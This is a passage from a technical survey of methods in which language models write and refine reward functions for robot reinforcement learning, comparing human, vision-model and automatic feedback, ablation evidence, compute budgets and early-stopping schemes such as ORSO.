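| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback led to better policies than automatic feedback with both methods on all three tasks. For REvolve, the ratings imply that the policy from the search guided by human feedback would win 57% to 60% of direct comparisons with the policy from the search guided by automatic feedback. For Eureka, the range is 61% to 67%.

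Human feedback also led to higher scores than automatic feedback on the hand-written task measures. This is more surprising than people preferring policies that other people had helped to select, because the automatic searches selected for those scores directly. REvolve's best humanoid reward led to an average speed of 5.67 with human feedback and 4.71 with automatic feedback. For driving, the best scores were closer, at 0.84 and 0.81. Hazra and colleagues suggest that automatic feedback works better for driving than for the humanoid because the driving score combines several aspects of performance, while the humanoid's score measures little besides speed.

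The comparison doesn't show whether the human ratings or the human comments helped. The human version replaced the task score $F$ with ratings and added comments, but its prompts kept the statistics for each reward term. The comments could account for the whole gain, even if the ratings were no better than $F$ or were worse.

The results also come from only two random seeds, because each round of 16 driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs, and each round of the other tasks took about 24 hours. With two searches per setting, one lucky search could produce a gap like the one between 4.71 and 5.67. The difference was in the same direction in all six comparisons, which makes pure luck less likely, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

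### Learning from the best and worst video

A full REvolve search needed 1,400 comparisons, with ten raters each judging 20 pairs in each of seven rounds. In-Context Preference Learning, the method in *ICPL*, needs 49. In each round, the language model writes six working reward functions, and one person picks the best and worst of the six resulting videos. The next prompt includes the code and statistics for those two functions and a summary of how the preferred reward has changed between rounds.

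The figure of 49 comes from treating each choice as a series of paired comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. Five rounds take 45 comparisons, and choosing the overall winner from the five round winners takes another four.

In the first experiments, a script replaced the human raters and picked the best and worst candidates by their task scores, which the language model never received. *ICPL* compares this with a version of Eureka that also trained six working candidates per round but included the scores in the prompt. The two performed about equally well on nine tasks. On Ant, for example, ICPL reached 12.0 and Eureka 10.9, while on the Allegro hand they reached 25.0 and 25.3. The language model therefore seems to need only the ranking when the judge is perfect.

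*ICPL* also reports needing at least 30 times fewer comparisons than older preference methods, which train a neural network to predict which behaviour people prefer. Much of that saving probably comes from the language model having the task description and environment code from the start, rather than from the preferences. With 15,000 comparisons, the best of the older methods scored 8.5 on Ant and 0.3 on Shadow Hand. Rewards that a language model wrote without any feedback scored 9.4 and 9.5 on the same tasks.

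Real raters are less reliable than a script. Five volunteers repeated the search on five tasks:

| Feedback | Quadcopter | Ant | Humanoid | Shadow Hand | Allegro hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.041 | 9.35 | 8.31 | 9.48 | 23.88 |
| Real people | −0.018 | 11.14 | 8.39 | 10.74 | 24.13 |
| Script using the task score | −0.020 | 12.04 | 9.23 | 13.23 | 25.03 |

On the last four tasks, human volunteers achieved between 9% and 67% of the script's gain, about a third on average. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The volunteers also worked with GPT-4o, while the other two rows used an older GPT-4, so the newer model may explain part of the volunteers' gain over no feedback.

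The case for human judges is stronger when a task has no good score. *ICPL* tried to make a humanoid jump like a real person. Most early policies lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which counts as a jump if the score only measures whether the robot leaves the ground. A volunteer passed over these in the first round and chose a policy that seemed to be attempting a two-legged jump but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it jumped. Of 20 new volunteers, 17 preferred the result to the best policy from 180 rewards written without feedback.

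A height score would have ranked that first choice near the bottom, but the volunteer chose it because it looked like a promising start. As with Eureka's humanoid, the vote compared two particular videos, so it can't show how reliably the method produces a good jump.

### What the raters' time buys

If raters watch the clips one after another, 20 pairs take 20 to 27 minutes per person, and a full REvolve search takes 23 to 31 hours of viewing in total. That is modest compared with the computation, but the viewing is spread over about two weeks, since there are seven driving rounds of 50 hours each, and ten people have to be available after every round. ICPL needs only one person and finishes within a day, but that person waits several hours between rounds. Its result also depends on one person's taste, whereas REvolve averages over ten people.

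Human viewers can't judge some qualities from video. *ICPL* left out a task in which a four-legged robot follows changing speed commands, because viewers could not tell whether it was obeying them. A simple formula can measure how closely the robot follows the commands.

REvolve's best driving reward may be another example. GPT-4's instructions called for a speed of 9 to 10.5 metres per second, but the printed code has a sign error. Its speed term gives the car at most 0.5 points inside that range and about 1.8 outside it. Since the code also caps the total at 1, a car travelling at 8.5 metres per second gets the maximum however it steers and wherever it is on the road, as long as it doesn't crash. If this is the code that ran, neither the human raters nor the hand-written score exposed the error. Raters placed REvolve's driving policy only 11 points below a human driver, but they could hardly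 have told 8.5 metres per second from 9.5 in a short clip. The hand-written score gives full marks for both speeds.

A short clip can also miss rare failures. If a car crashes once every ten minutes on average, a 40-second clip will show a crash only about 6% of the time. A script can check hours of driving for crashes, so it makes sense to measure such failures automatically and have people judge style.

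### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models, which take images or video as well as text, can do the same jobs without the wait. In *VIRAL* (2025), the rewriting step can use either a person's comments or a model's description of the video. In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025), which trains simulated bodies that have muscles, a vision-language model criticises a video of the policy and a language model edits the reward. The critic's prompt lists the reward terms and their weights, so it can connect a fault in the movement to a particular term. Text2Reward's users could not do this because they didn't see the code.

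Ranking is harder to delegate to a model if its judgements are noisy. *WorldGym* (2025) reports high accuracy when GPT-4o decides from sampled frames whether a robot completed a described task. But that is a yes-or-no question with a stated goal, and choosing the better of two gaits is probably harder. *GoalLadder* (2025) uses Elo-style ratings to reduce the effect of noisy judgements, though it uses a vision-language model to find goals for an agent and doesn't search over reward code.

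*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, because its judge has neither a task score nor a task description. The paper focuses on environments that the agent has to explore, such as one where a closed drawer hides an object. A task description that mentioned the object would reveal something the agent is supposed to discover.

The search starts with ten reward functions, which the model writes from prompts that give it ten different personas. At regular points in training, a script samples frames from each policy's attempts, always including the first and last frame. The judge compares two policies at a time, names a winner and labels each attempt as a success, a failure or uncertain.

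The pairings follow a Swiss-system tournament, a chess format in which players meet opponents with similar records and avoid rematches. Five rounds with ten candidates take 25 comparisons, instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. Another prompt then uses the tournament results and each candidate's history to decide whether to keep training it, drop it or rewrite its reward.

In most of the environments, Triantafyllidis and colleagues trained ten policies on each reward and used the median one for judging. This protects against lucky runs far better than Eureka's single training run per candidate, but takes ten times as much training. They report that WATERFALL outperformed Eureka, Text2Reward and other methods, most clearly where the agent had to explore. The other methods kept their usual inputs, such as task descriptions, which should have favoured them. However, the methods therefore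 differed in both the information available and how they searched. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives such differences in feedback as one reason why published methods are hard to compare.

A judge that isn't given a goal has to infer one from the images. Triantafyllidis and colleagues acknowledge that its judgements depend on its pretraining and that the same behaviour can fit several goals. Inferring the goal may work when the scene suggests an obvious purpose, such as opening a drawer. It would not have worked for Text2Reward's robot, because only the user knew which way up the robot should lie.

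## Which feedback makes the rewriting better

Most of the systems described so far combine several kinds of feedback in one prompt, so their overall results don't show which kind helped. The table lists the main kinds and gives an example of what the language model could learn from each about a cabinet reward that failed.

| Signal | What the model could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Error trace | Line 12 uses a variable that doesn't exist |
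| Final task score | The policy opened the door in 5% of attempts |
| Score over time | Success peaked at 40% halfway through training, then fell |
| Curves for each reward term | The gripper reached the handle, but the door's angle hardly changed |
| Trajectory summary | In one failed attempt, the gripper closed at step 40, 3 cm from the handle |
| Video | The arm leans on the door while it pulls |
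| The model's own written analysis | The bonus for closing the gripper probably starts too early |

A written analysis can help by picking out the numbers that matter and naming a cause that the next edit can address, even though it contains no new measurements.

To measure how much a feedback signal helps, an experimenter has to remove it and keep the rest of the loop the same, which comparisons between whole systems don't do. Chang and colleagues ran four methods with the same language model on six Isaac Gym tasks, and the average normalised scores were 1.46 for Eureka, 1.85 for REvolve, 2.15 for RF-Agent and 2.49 for their own R2E. All four methods give the model statistics on the reward terms, but they differ in how they choose parents, how much history they include and what they ask the model to do, so the ranking doesn't show which feedback helped.

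### Error traces

An error trace is useful only when code crashes, and not every method uses it even then. RF-Agent sends the trace back to the model for repair. MLREF adds the latest improvement plan and the environment code, and asks the model to find the cause and suggest how to avoid similar errors. CARD discards the broken code and asks for a new version, because a model trying to remove an error may also change the reward's logic. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that a repaired reward can drift away from the design the model described. This is one reason RF-Agent corrects the description afterwards.

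None of these papers tests error traces separately. According to *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, 12% of CARD's code failed to run, against 17% of Eureka's, but CARD relies on type annotations in the environment description instead of traces. At a 12% failure rate, CARD needs about 1.14 drafts for each one that runs, so repairing failures would save little. Traces should matter more in an unfamiliar simulator where most drafts crash.

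### Scores and term curves

Eureka still provides the most direct test of the term curves. Ma and colleagues reduced the training report to the task score at successive checkpoints. The report still showed when the policy improved and levelled off, but it gave GPT-4 no values for the individual terms. The average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%. The paper's chart of per-task results shows a loss on most tasks and a larger one on tasks with many state variables. Ma and colleagues suggest that targeted edits help more when a reward has to combine many variables.

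This is good evidence that the longer report helped. Besides the curves, the shortened report apparently also left out the episode lengths and the advice on flat and oversized terms, which would make little sense without the curves. The 28.6% therefore measures the combined effect of the curves and the rules for reading them.

The 28.6% loss from removing the curves is also an average over independent searches, whereas Eureka's main results take the best of five. Ma and colleagues chose the average because it shows changes in the model's behavior more clearly. Someone who runs five searches and keeps the best reward might lose less without the curves, since one of the five may find a good reward by chance.

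The cabinet task's very high normalised scores may have a large influence here too, since the limit of 3 per task seems to apply only to the headline average. If eight of the nine Isaac tasks had a normalised score of 1 and the cabinet had a score of 8, halving the cabinet's score alone would lower the average by 25%. The chart shows losses on other tasks as well, so the cabinet can't explain the whole effect, but it could explain much of it.

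The test used GPT-4 from March 2023. A newer model might make better use of the curves, or it might write such good rewards that the curves help less. Gao et al. and Liu et al. used newer models but kept the term statistics in their ablations, so their results don't show which.

Less evidence exists on whether the score helps the rewriter. ICPL's results with a simulated judge suggest that the exact score adds little once the prompt contains a ranking and the term curves. However, ICPL also showed the model a bad example, which Eureka doesn't, and that could have made up for the missing scores.

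### Individual attempts

Term curves average over many attempts, so they can hide what happened in any one of them. CARD's trajectory feedback instead describes two individual attempts. After training, a script runs the policy and picks the attempts with the highest and lowest total reward. For each, it reports whether the attempt succeeded and lists the reward, the individual terms and some of the observations at regular intervals. If the attempt with the highest reward failed, the language model has direct evidence of a loophole in the reward function.

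The CARD paper tested its three kinds of feedback by removing each in turn on three Meta-World tasks: unlocking a door, opening a drawer and pressing a handle from the side. The complete version did best, and removing any one kind could cause a large drop in success. The paper gives these results as learning curves, averaged over five training seeds.

The types of feedback in these comparisons overlap. Process feedback contains both the success rate over time and the term values, so removing it removes two of the signals in the table above. Preference feedback includes excerpts from two attempts in the same format as trajectory feedback, so the version without trajectory feedback may still have shown the model some trajectories.

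Preference feedback can also affect only the second rewrite in these experiments, because the first draft always goes to training and CARD makes only two rewrites. It is unclear whether the version without this feedback kept the preference check. If it dropped the check too, every rewrite went to training, and the model received training statistics where it would otherwise have received preferences.

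The paper's case study of the door-unlocking task illustrates how hard it is to attribute an improvement to one kind of feedback. The first draft of the reward function had placeholders for an orientation term and a rotation term but no code for either. After process and trajectory feedback, GPT-4 deleted the orientation term, wrote a rotation term and changed the weights, but the success rate didn't improve. After preference feedback, GPT-4 removed the rotation term and added a bonus of 10 for completing the task, and the success rate rose sharply.

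The paper's explanation is plausible, because a reminder that successes should earn more than failures could easily prompt a success bonus. But CARD keeps the entire conversation in the prompt, so the model still had the earlier process and trajectory feedback when it wrote the successful version. The rotation term was also a guess. A comment in the code describes it as a placeholder that would need the actual logic for measuring rotation, so removing it might have helped on its own.

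In *R\**, a numerical optimiser uses the preference labels, so the method's advantage over Eureka isn't evidence for putting preferences in the prompt.

### Video

*Evolutionary Reward Design and Optimization with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Narin, 2024) extends Eureka with images. Its method, EROM, uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The first prompt includes a picture of the robot standing idle. Later prompts include the usual statistics and a one-minute video of the best policy, divided into 200 frames.

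Narin compared EROM with Eureka on two running tasks in three ways. The general test ran both methods for five rounds of eight candidates. The video test gave the model the same earlier reward code with and without a video, and generated 32 new candidates each way. The image test generated 32 first drafts with and without the picture of the idle robot. In each case, Narin retrained the best reward five times and averaged the scores:

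| Test | Ant, with pictures | Ant, without | Humanoid, with pictures | Humanoid, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 7.27 ± 0.36 | 3.68 ± 0.71 | 5.26 ± 0.29 | 4.21 ± 0.53 |
| Video only | 6.13 ± 0.95 | 3.38 ± 0.39 | 5.42 ± 0.27 | 4.81 ± 0.70 |
| Idle image only | 6.38 ± 1.89 | 1.76 ± 0.87 | 3.17 ± 0.30 | 5.33 ± 0.39 |

The general test combines the picture and the video, so it can't separate their effects. The video test is much better designed because both versions had the same starting reward, numerical feedback and number of new candidates. The version with video did better on both robots.

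The image test is a reason for caution about how much the video helps. A picture of a motionless robot apparently raised Ant's score by 4.6 and lowered the humanoid's by 2.2. There is no obvious reason for the picture to have such large and opposite effects, so the best of 32 drafts probably varies a lot from one batch to the next. The ± figures don't include that variation because they come from retraining a single reward. If luck can move the humanoid's score by 2.2, the video's apparent gain of 0.6 is weak evidence that it helped. The gain of 2.75 on Ant is harder to dismiss, but it also comes from one pair of batches. Narin describes the study as a proof of concept with a limited budget, and says its conclusions about visual feedback are tentative.

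RDA's lead over Eureka comes from a comparison between two complete systems, so it supports video less directly than Narin's small test does.

### The model's own analysis

Liu and colleagues tested a version of MLREF that skips the written comparison with earlier rounds and goes directly from the raw training feedback to the plan:

| Version | Ant | Block Stack | Bottle Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MLREF | 12.47 ± 0.30 | 0.313 ± 0.244 | 0.987 ± 0.012 |
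| No written analysis | 9.58 ± 0.55 | 0.057 ± 0.032 | 0.639 ± 0.401 |
| Share of full performance | 77% | 18% | 65% |

The average share is 53.3%, or 71% without Block Stack, where the full method's own results are erratic. The model had the raw training feedback in both versions, so this result measures the effect of analyzing the statistics. Eureka's 28.6% measures something different, and comparing the two figures doesn't show that analysis matters more than term curves.

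The ablation also removed two analyses that MLREF performs before any training. One covers what success requires and which behaviours could interfere with it. The other lists the environment's variables with their types and shapes, which helps the model avoid undefined variables later. The full method reuses both in every round. Some of the performance loss could come from missing this preparation, which isn't feedback. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran in reasoning mode throughout, so even the version without written analysis produced some reasoning before each answer.

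RF-Agent's ablations separate the model's first description of its design from the later correction. Without the first description, the score fell from 6.22 to 5.08 on Ant and from 22.52 to 18.07 on the Allegro hand. Without the correction, it fell to 5.94 and 18.55. (Removing both had the larger effect reported earlier.)

The first description can help immediately because it makes the model plan before coding. The correction is written after the code, so it can affect only later steps, mainly through the prompts that include it. The correction is therefore a more direct test of feedback. Its benefit was about twice the standard deviation across training runs on the Allegro hand, but too small to distinguish from chance on Ant.

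Any benefit from the model's rating of each reward belongs to selection, because the rewriting prompts don't use the rating as feedback.

### Correct, wrong and blank evidence

An extra analysis step could help simply because it gives the model more text, whatever that text contains. *REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) reports the most informative test of this, though it evolves policies instead of rewards. The language model writes the controller itself as code, so there is no reinforcement learning, and a script can score each candidate by running it.

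A script draws an image that summarises each parent program's behaviour, including plots of the movement and a timeline of the actions. A model in the role of Critic receives the image, the score and the task description, and writes a diagnosis. The same model in the role of Actor then receives the diagnosis and the parent's code, but not the image, and writes a new program.

The test used Acrobot, a standard problem in which a two-link arm has to swing itself upwards. In one version, the Critic received the correct image for each parent. In two others, it received an image that belonged to a different program or a blank image. The fourth version had no Critic and spent the saved calls on more new programs, with the parent's scores in place of a diagnosis. All versions had the same budget of language-model calls and used the same ten random seeds:

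| Evidence | Final score | Best score so far, averaged over the search | Calls to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct image | −0.135 | −0.285 | 5.5 |
| Blank image | −0.139 | −0.362 | 9.5 |
| No Critic | −0.137 | −0.345 | 10.3 |
| Wrong image | −0.143 | −0.427 | 14.7 |

With correct images, the search needed about half as many calls as with no Critic, and its average score during the search was significantly higher ($p = 0.012$). With a blank image, the search did no better than with no Critic, so the extra call alone doesn't explain the gain. With the wrong images, the search was slower than with no Critic.

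The final scores were much closer. Correct images improved the final score by only 0.002 compared with having no Critic, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.18$). Every search in all four versions reached the target, so better feedback had little room to improve the final score. A harder task might show a difference, but this experiment supports only a gain in speed.

Even the size of that gain is uncertain. In a separate set of searches limited to 20 calls, the versions with and without a Critic each solved Acrobot with six of ten seeds, and Wang found no significant difference between them. By contrast, all ten seeds succeeded in the image test, with an average of 5.5 calls, so results evidently vary a lot between sets of runs.

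The wrong-image result is probably the most useful one for reward search, where feedback can mislead in less obvious ways, as with the labels in Eureka's logs and the possible false alarms in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. More feedback isn't necessarily better if some of it points to the wrong cause.

It is less clear how the speed gain would carry over to reward search. REFLEX limits calls to the language model, and the Critic uses about 40% of them. In a 50-call search on another task, the version with a Critic tested 27 programs on average and the version without one tested 48. In reward search, each test is a training run that usually takes far more computation than a call, so a comparison with equal training instead of equal calls would favour the Critic more. On the other hand, a diagnosis leaves more doubt about what to change in a reward, because a reward affects behaviour only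 through training. A policy program controls behaviour directly, so if a simulated lander brakes too late, the diagnosis may point to a particular line.

### Designing a cleaner test

For reward search, term curves and video have the most direct evidence, because Eureka's ablation and Narin's video test changed the feedback while keeping the model and the number of candidates the same. Both suggest a benefit, but neither reliably estimates its size. The evidence for trajectory summaries, preference feedback and written analysis is more confounded, because the ablations also removed other things or left part of the signal in place. No comparable test isolates the effect of error traces or the final score.

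A cleaner test could start with a fixed set of parent reward functions, each with a saved training log, sample attempts and video. For each kind of feedback, the same language model would write the same number of new candidates from each parent. All candidates would train for the same number of steps with the same set of random seeds, and the best in each group would be the one with the highest task score. Starting from identical parents prevents an early lucky candidate from changing the rest of the comparison.

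One group should receive a report from the wrong candidate, as in REFLEX. If that report helped as much as the correct one, the benefit would have to come from the extra text or the general advice in the prompt. The parents should also range from complete failures to rewards that nearly work, because a signal may be useful only at some stages. Preference feedback, for example, needs at least one recorded success.

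The number of parents matters more than the number of times each winning reward is retrained. Suppose that a signal improves the best candidate's score by half a standard deviation of the differences between matched groups. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.5}\right)^2 \approx 31$$

parents. With 32 parents, 16 candidates per group and three kinds of report (scores alone, term curves, and curves from the wrong candidate), that comes to 1,536 training runs. Ma and colleagues used 400 for each task in their main experiments, so this is about as much training as they spent on four tasks.

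Such a test would measure the quality of single rewrites. Researchers would still need to run complete searches to find out whether better rewrites lead to a better final reward. They should record the best score after every round, because REFLEX's results show that feedback can speed up a search without clearly improving its final result.

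## How many candidates a search needs and what they cost

One search usually trains about 80 policies, and the clean test of feedback outlined above would train 1,536. Whether either is affordable depends mainly on the cost of a single training run. The total cost is roughly

$$C = S \cdot T \cdot K \cdot c \;+\; n \cdot c' \;+\; L$$

where $S$ is the number of independent searches, $T$ the number of rounds in each, $K$ the number of candidates per round and $c$ the cost of one training run. The winning reward then trains $n$ more policies at a cost of $c'$ each, and $L$ is the bill for the language model.

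Eureka's main experiments ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, plus five final trainings. This adds up to 405 training runs per task, which is an upper limit because code that crashes uses almost no training.

The final training runs can still be a large part of the total if they are longer than the candidates' runs. Liu and colleagues trained with each of MLREF's candidate rewards for 3,000 epochs and with the final rewards for 20,000, so the five final runs account for 29% of all the training on a task.

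### Training runs and model calls

One Eureka search took less than a day on eight A100 GPUs, or at most 192 GPU-hours, so five took at most 960. Ma and colleagues say four older V100 GPUs would be enough, because each of the 16 simultaneous runs needs at most 8 GB of memory.

REvolve's searches were far more expensive. Hazra and colleagues used 16 A100s for about 50 hours per round on the driving task, which over seven rounds comes to

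$$16 \times 50 \times 7 = 5{,}600 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

The humanoid and the door-opening hand took about 24 hours per round, or roughly 2,700 GPU-hours per search. The main comparison covered REvolve and Eureka, each with human and with automatic feedback, on three tasks and with two random seeds. At these rates, the comparison needed about 88,000 GPU-hours, or ten years on a single GPU. A third seed would have added five years.

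The table compares these figures with R2E's, which Chang and colleagues measured on four RTX 4090s. The GPUs differ, so only the large gaps are informative.

| Search | Candidates | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E, Ant | 80 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| R2E, Shadow Hand | 80 | 27 | 0.3 |
| R2E, Allegro hand | 80 | 48 | 0.6 |
| Eureka, any task | 80 | under 192 | under 2.4 |
| REvolve, humanoid or door | 112 | 2,700 | 24 |
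| REvolve, driving | 112 | 5,600 | 50 |

A driving candidate took over 1,000 times as long as an Ant candidate. Much of the gap probably comes from the simulators. R2E's experiments ran 4,096 copies of Ant at once on the GPU, whereas the driving agent learned from camera images in a detailed street simulator.

The cost of model calls varies much less between tasks than the cost of training. R2E's search on Ant used about 73,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) in prompts and about 38,000 in answers. At Qwen3-Max's discounted batch price of 0.0016 yuan per 1,000 input tokens and 0.0064 per 1,000 output tokens, the calls for the whole search cost 0.36 yuan, or about 5 US cents. The calls for the Allegro hand task cost 0.32 yuan, although its training took 15 times as long. The most expensive of the 14 tasks cost 0.74 yuan in calls.

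The model would be the larger expense on Ant only if a GPU cost less than 2 cents an hour. On the Allegro hand, the break-even price is about a tenth of a cent. GPU time would still cost more with models that reason at length before answering, which produce more tokens. If each of the 80 answers ran to 10,000 tokens, the output would cost only about 5 yuan at the same price.

Calls to the language model take a noticeable share of the search time on fast tasks. Chang and colleagues report one to three minutes of generation per round, so five rounds take 5 to 15 minutes. That is 10% to 31% of a 48-minute search on Ant, but at most 2% of a 12-hour search on the Allegro hand.

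Model calls can also become expensive if an agent runs the whole search. *LLMZero* (2026) describes searches for better ways to train language models with reinforcement learning. An autonomous agent that had to carry the full conversation from one decision to the next cost 73 times as much in model calls as a fixed workflow, so the experimenters limited it to under 700 GPU-hours. Eureka and its successors use fixed workflows with short prompts, which keeps $L$ small.

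### More rounds or wider rounds

For a fixed number of candidates, a search can have many small rounds or a few large ones. Ma and colleagues compared the best of 32 first drafts, generated in one batch, with the best candidate after two ordinary rounds of 16. The two rounds did better on both the Isaac tasks and the two-handed tasks.

Comparing two rounds of 16 candidates with a single batch of 32 is a good test of whether rewriting helps. If rewrites were no better than new first drafts, the results should match. Larger batches also bring diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 32 is 2.07 above it, so doubling the batch adds only 0.3 standard deviations.

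Ma and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary search is indispensable to Eureka's final performance. Their test supports this indirectly, because it stops at 32 candidates and the full search uses 80. They didn't compare 80 first drafts with five rounds of 16, or one search of 400 candidates with the five searches of 80 that they ran.

Chang and colleagues give the most detailed figures for reward search. They first varied the number of rounds, with 16 candidates in each, and then the number of candidates per round, with five rounds. The table combines both experiments, sorted by total candidates. The score is speed for Ant, the number of targets for the Allegro hand, and the success rate for the pen task.

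| Rounds × candidates | Total | Ant | Allegro hand | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 16.58 | 0.387 |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.07 | 0.605 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.93 | 0.755 |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.63 | 0.652 |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 23.45 | 0.897 |
| 7 × 16 | 112 | 7.68 | 24.07 | 0.917 |
| 5 × 24 | 120 | 7.98 | 24.40 | 0.953 |

Five rounds of 8 candidates beat three rounds of 16 on all three tasks, with eight fewer training runs. On Ant, even five rounds of 4 did better than three rounds of 16. The 40-candidate and 48-candidate searches both include 32 rewrites, so the eight extra runs in the larger search were all first drafts. Spreading the rewrites over four rounds instead of two seems to have helped more than those extra drafts.

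Once a search has five rounds of 16 candidates, widening each round improves results more per extra candidate than adding two more rounds, on all three tasks. Going from one round to five brought 85% to 96% of the improvement that seven rounds brought. On Ant, two more rounds added 0.42 to the speed for 32 extra candidates, while widening each of the five rounds to 24 candidates added 0.72 for 40.

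These results come from one method on three tasks, and the differences are often small. The gap between the 40-candidate and 48-candidate searches is about half a standard error on the Allegro hand, 1.6 standard errors on Ant and 2.1 on the pen task, and these errors don't include random variation between searches.

R2E's schedule also changes with the number of rounds, because its mix of exploratory and cautious prompts depends on how much of the search remains. The five-round search had 12 exploratory rewrites out of 32 and the three-round search had 8 out of 32, so the mix may explain some of the difference between them. For the same reason, the rows for one, three, five and seven rounds aren't stages of a single search. In its fifth round, a seven-round search still writes six exploratory candidates, while a five-round search writes none.

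Searching in small rounds can also take longer. With 16 GPUs and one candidate on each, five rounds of 8 candidates take as long as five training runs, while three rounds of 16 take as long as three.

#### Evidence from other program searches

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) compares ways to split a budget between restarts and longer searches when a language model writes control heuristics. For roughly the first four iterations, restarting brought a larger expected gain than continuing. Half of the searches had found their best heuristic by then, but the average search found its best at iteration eight. With a budget of 20 iterations or more, the best plans consisted mostly of searches of 10 or 20 iterations, and one-iteration searches fell clearly behind as the budget grew. These results are consistent with Eureka's use of several rounds and several restarts, but they don't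 show that five of each is the right number.

The best split may differ between methods. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three program-search methods on five optimisation tasks, with 40 independent searches of 200 candidates for each combination. On a task of scheduling work for language-model servers, with a budget of about 800 candidates, one method did best with four searches of 196 and another with 36 searches of 22. Oved and colleagues recommend measuring the whole grid and say that predicting the best split without doing so is still an open question.

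Copying their grid for reward search would take 8,000 training runs per method and task. Those runs would take a manageable 320 GPU-hours at R2E's rate on Ant, but 400,000 GPU-hours at REvolve's rate for driving.

### What a stronger model changes

Since model calls cost so little, a better language model is an obvious way to improve a search without more training. Chang and colleagues ran both Eureka and R2E with three models:

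| Task | Method | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Eureka | 3.89 | 6.59 | 6.36 |
| Ant | R2E | 6.21 | 7.26 | 7.26 |
| Shadow Hand | Eureka | 0.16 | 4.93 | 7.90 |
| Shadow Hand | R2E | 0.56 | 8.96 | 9.63 |

Replacing Qwen3-Max with GPT-5.4 did not improve results on Ant, but scores on Shadow Hand rose with each change of model. A stronger model seems to help most when the task is hard for the current model.

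These scores and the budget table show roughly how many training runs a stronger model can replace. On Ant, R2E scored 6.21 with Qwen3-Coder-Flash and 80 candidates, and 6.08 with Qwen3-Max and 20. With 80 candidates, GPT-5.6-sol-max scored 7.99 on Ant and 0.977 on the pen task, about the same as Qwen3-Max with 120. On the pen task, 40 extra candidates take about 16 GPU-hours, whereas the stronger model would add less than a dollar to the bill even if it cost ten times as much as Qwen3-Max.

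The exchange rate is uncertain because it is based on single searches, and Chang and colleagues varied the number of candidates with only one model. Repeating the budget experiment with several models would show whether a stronger model needs fewer rounds, fewer candidates per round, or neither.

More candidates may not make up for a weak model. On the two-handed tasks, Gao and colleagues gave each method 512 candidates written by GPT-4o-mini. Eureka and REvolve reached less than half of human performance on tasks such as twisting off a bottle cap and stacking blocks. When Liu and colleagues later ran Eureka with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 80 candidates, it twisted off the bottle cap 99% of the time. That is a very large improvement with less than a sixth of the candidates, though the final policies may have been trained for different lengths of time in the two papers.

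The same task accounts for much of MLREF's drop to 40.9% of full performance when Liu and colleagues switched to GPT-4o:

| Model | Ant | Block Stack | Bottle Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.47 | 0.313 | 0.987 |
| GPT-4o | 10.77 | 0.101 | 0.041 |
| Share of full performance | 86% | 32% | 4% |

The 40.9% therefore averages a modest loss on Ant with a near-total failure on the bottle cap. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran in reasoning mode, which GPT-4o doesn't have, so the difference could come from a better model, more reasoning per answer, or both. MLREF may depend on the language model more than Eureka does, because each MLREF round needs a correct analysis, plan and implementation.

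### When to stop

Most searches run for a fixed number of rounds. Chang and colleagues chose five because gains shrank after that in preliminary experiments. REvolve stops after a set number of rounds or when a policy matches human-level driving, but many tasks have no comparable human benchmark. Hazra and colleagues found that REvolve's improvement had levelled off by round five, so the last two rounds on the driving task took 1,600 GPU-hours for little gain. Two extra rounds of R2E on Ant take about 1.3 GPU-hours, so it is much easier to justify continuing for a small improvement.

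A sensible stopping rule would compare the expected gain from another round with the compute it requires, but the scores so far are a poor guide to that gain. In R2E's pot-lifting example, every first-round reward scored zero but the search later succeeded, so a rule that stopped when nothing worked would have ended it too early. An apparent improvement can also be luck, since each candidate trains only once. Training the old and new best rewards five times each would be a better test, but those ten runs are more than half of the 16 needed for another round.

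Chang and colleagues do not resolve when to stop a search or how to adjust the number of rounds and candidates while it is running.

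## Making each evaluation cheaper

Eureka trains every candidate's policy to the end, even one that has scored zero for the first 90% of training. Each round carries only one reward forward, so the other 15 runs contribute little more than a ranking, which may have been clear much earlier. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) still trained a new policy from scratch on every candidate, with the benchmark's published settings.

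Searches over other parts of training already stop weak runs early. In *LLMZero*, which searches for ways to train language models, a model compares each run's curves with those of the best completed run every 15 minutes and decides whether to continue the run. It stopped 62.1% of runs, which reduced GPU use by an estimated 40% to 60%. A reward search can also stop weak runs, reuse old policies, test candidates on a problem that takes less compute, or try to reduce the number of candidates it needs.

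### ORSO: training in slices

ORSO (Online Reward Selection and Policy Optimization), the method of Zhang and colleagues, treats the choice between rewards as a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one without spending too many coins on the others. In ORSO, each reward is a machine, and a coin is a short slice of training:

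1. GPT-4 writes a set of $K$ rewards. A script runs each one briefly with a random policy and discards any that crash or return infinite or undefined values.
2. Each reward gets its own policy with random starting weights.
3. A selection rule picks one reward, and its policy trains for one slice, a hundredth of a normal run.
4. The program measures that policy's task score, updates its estimates and picks again.

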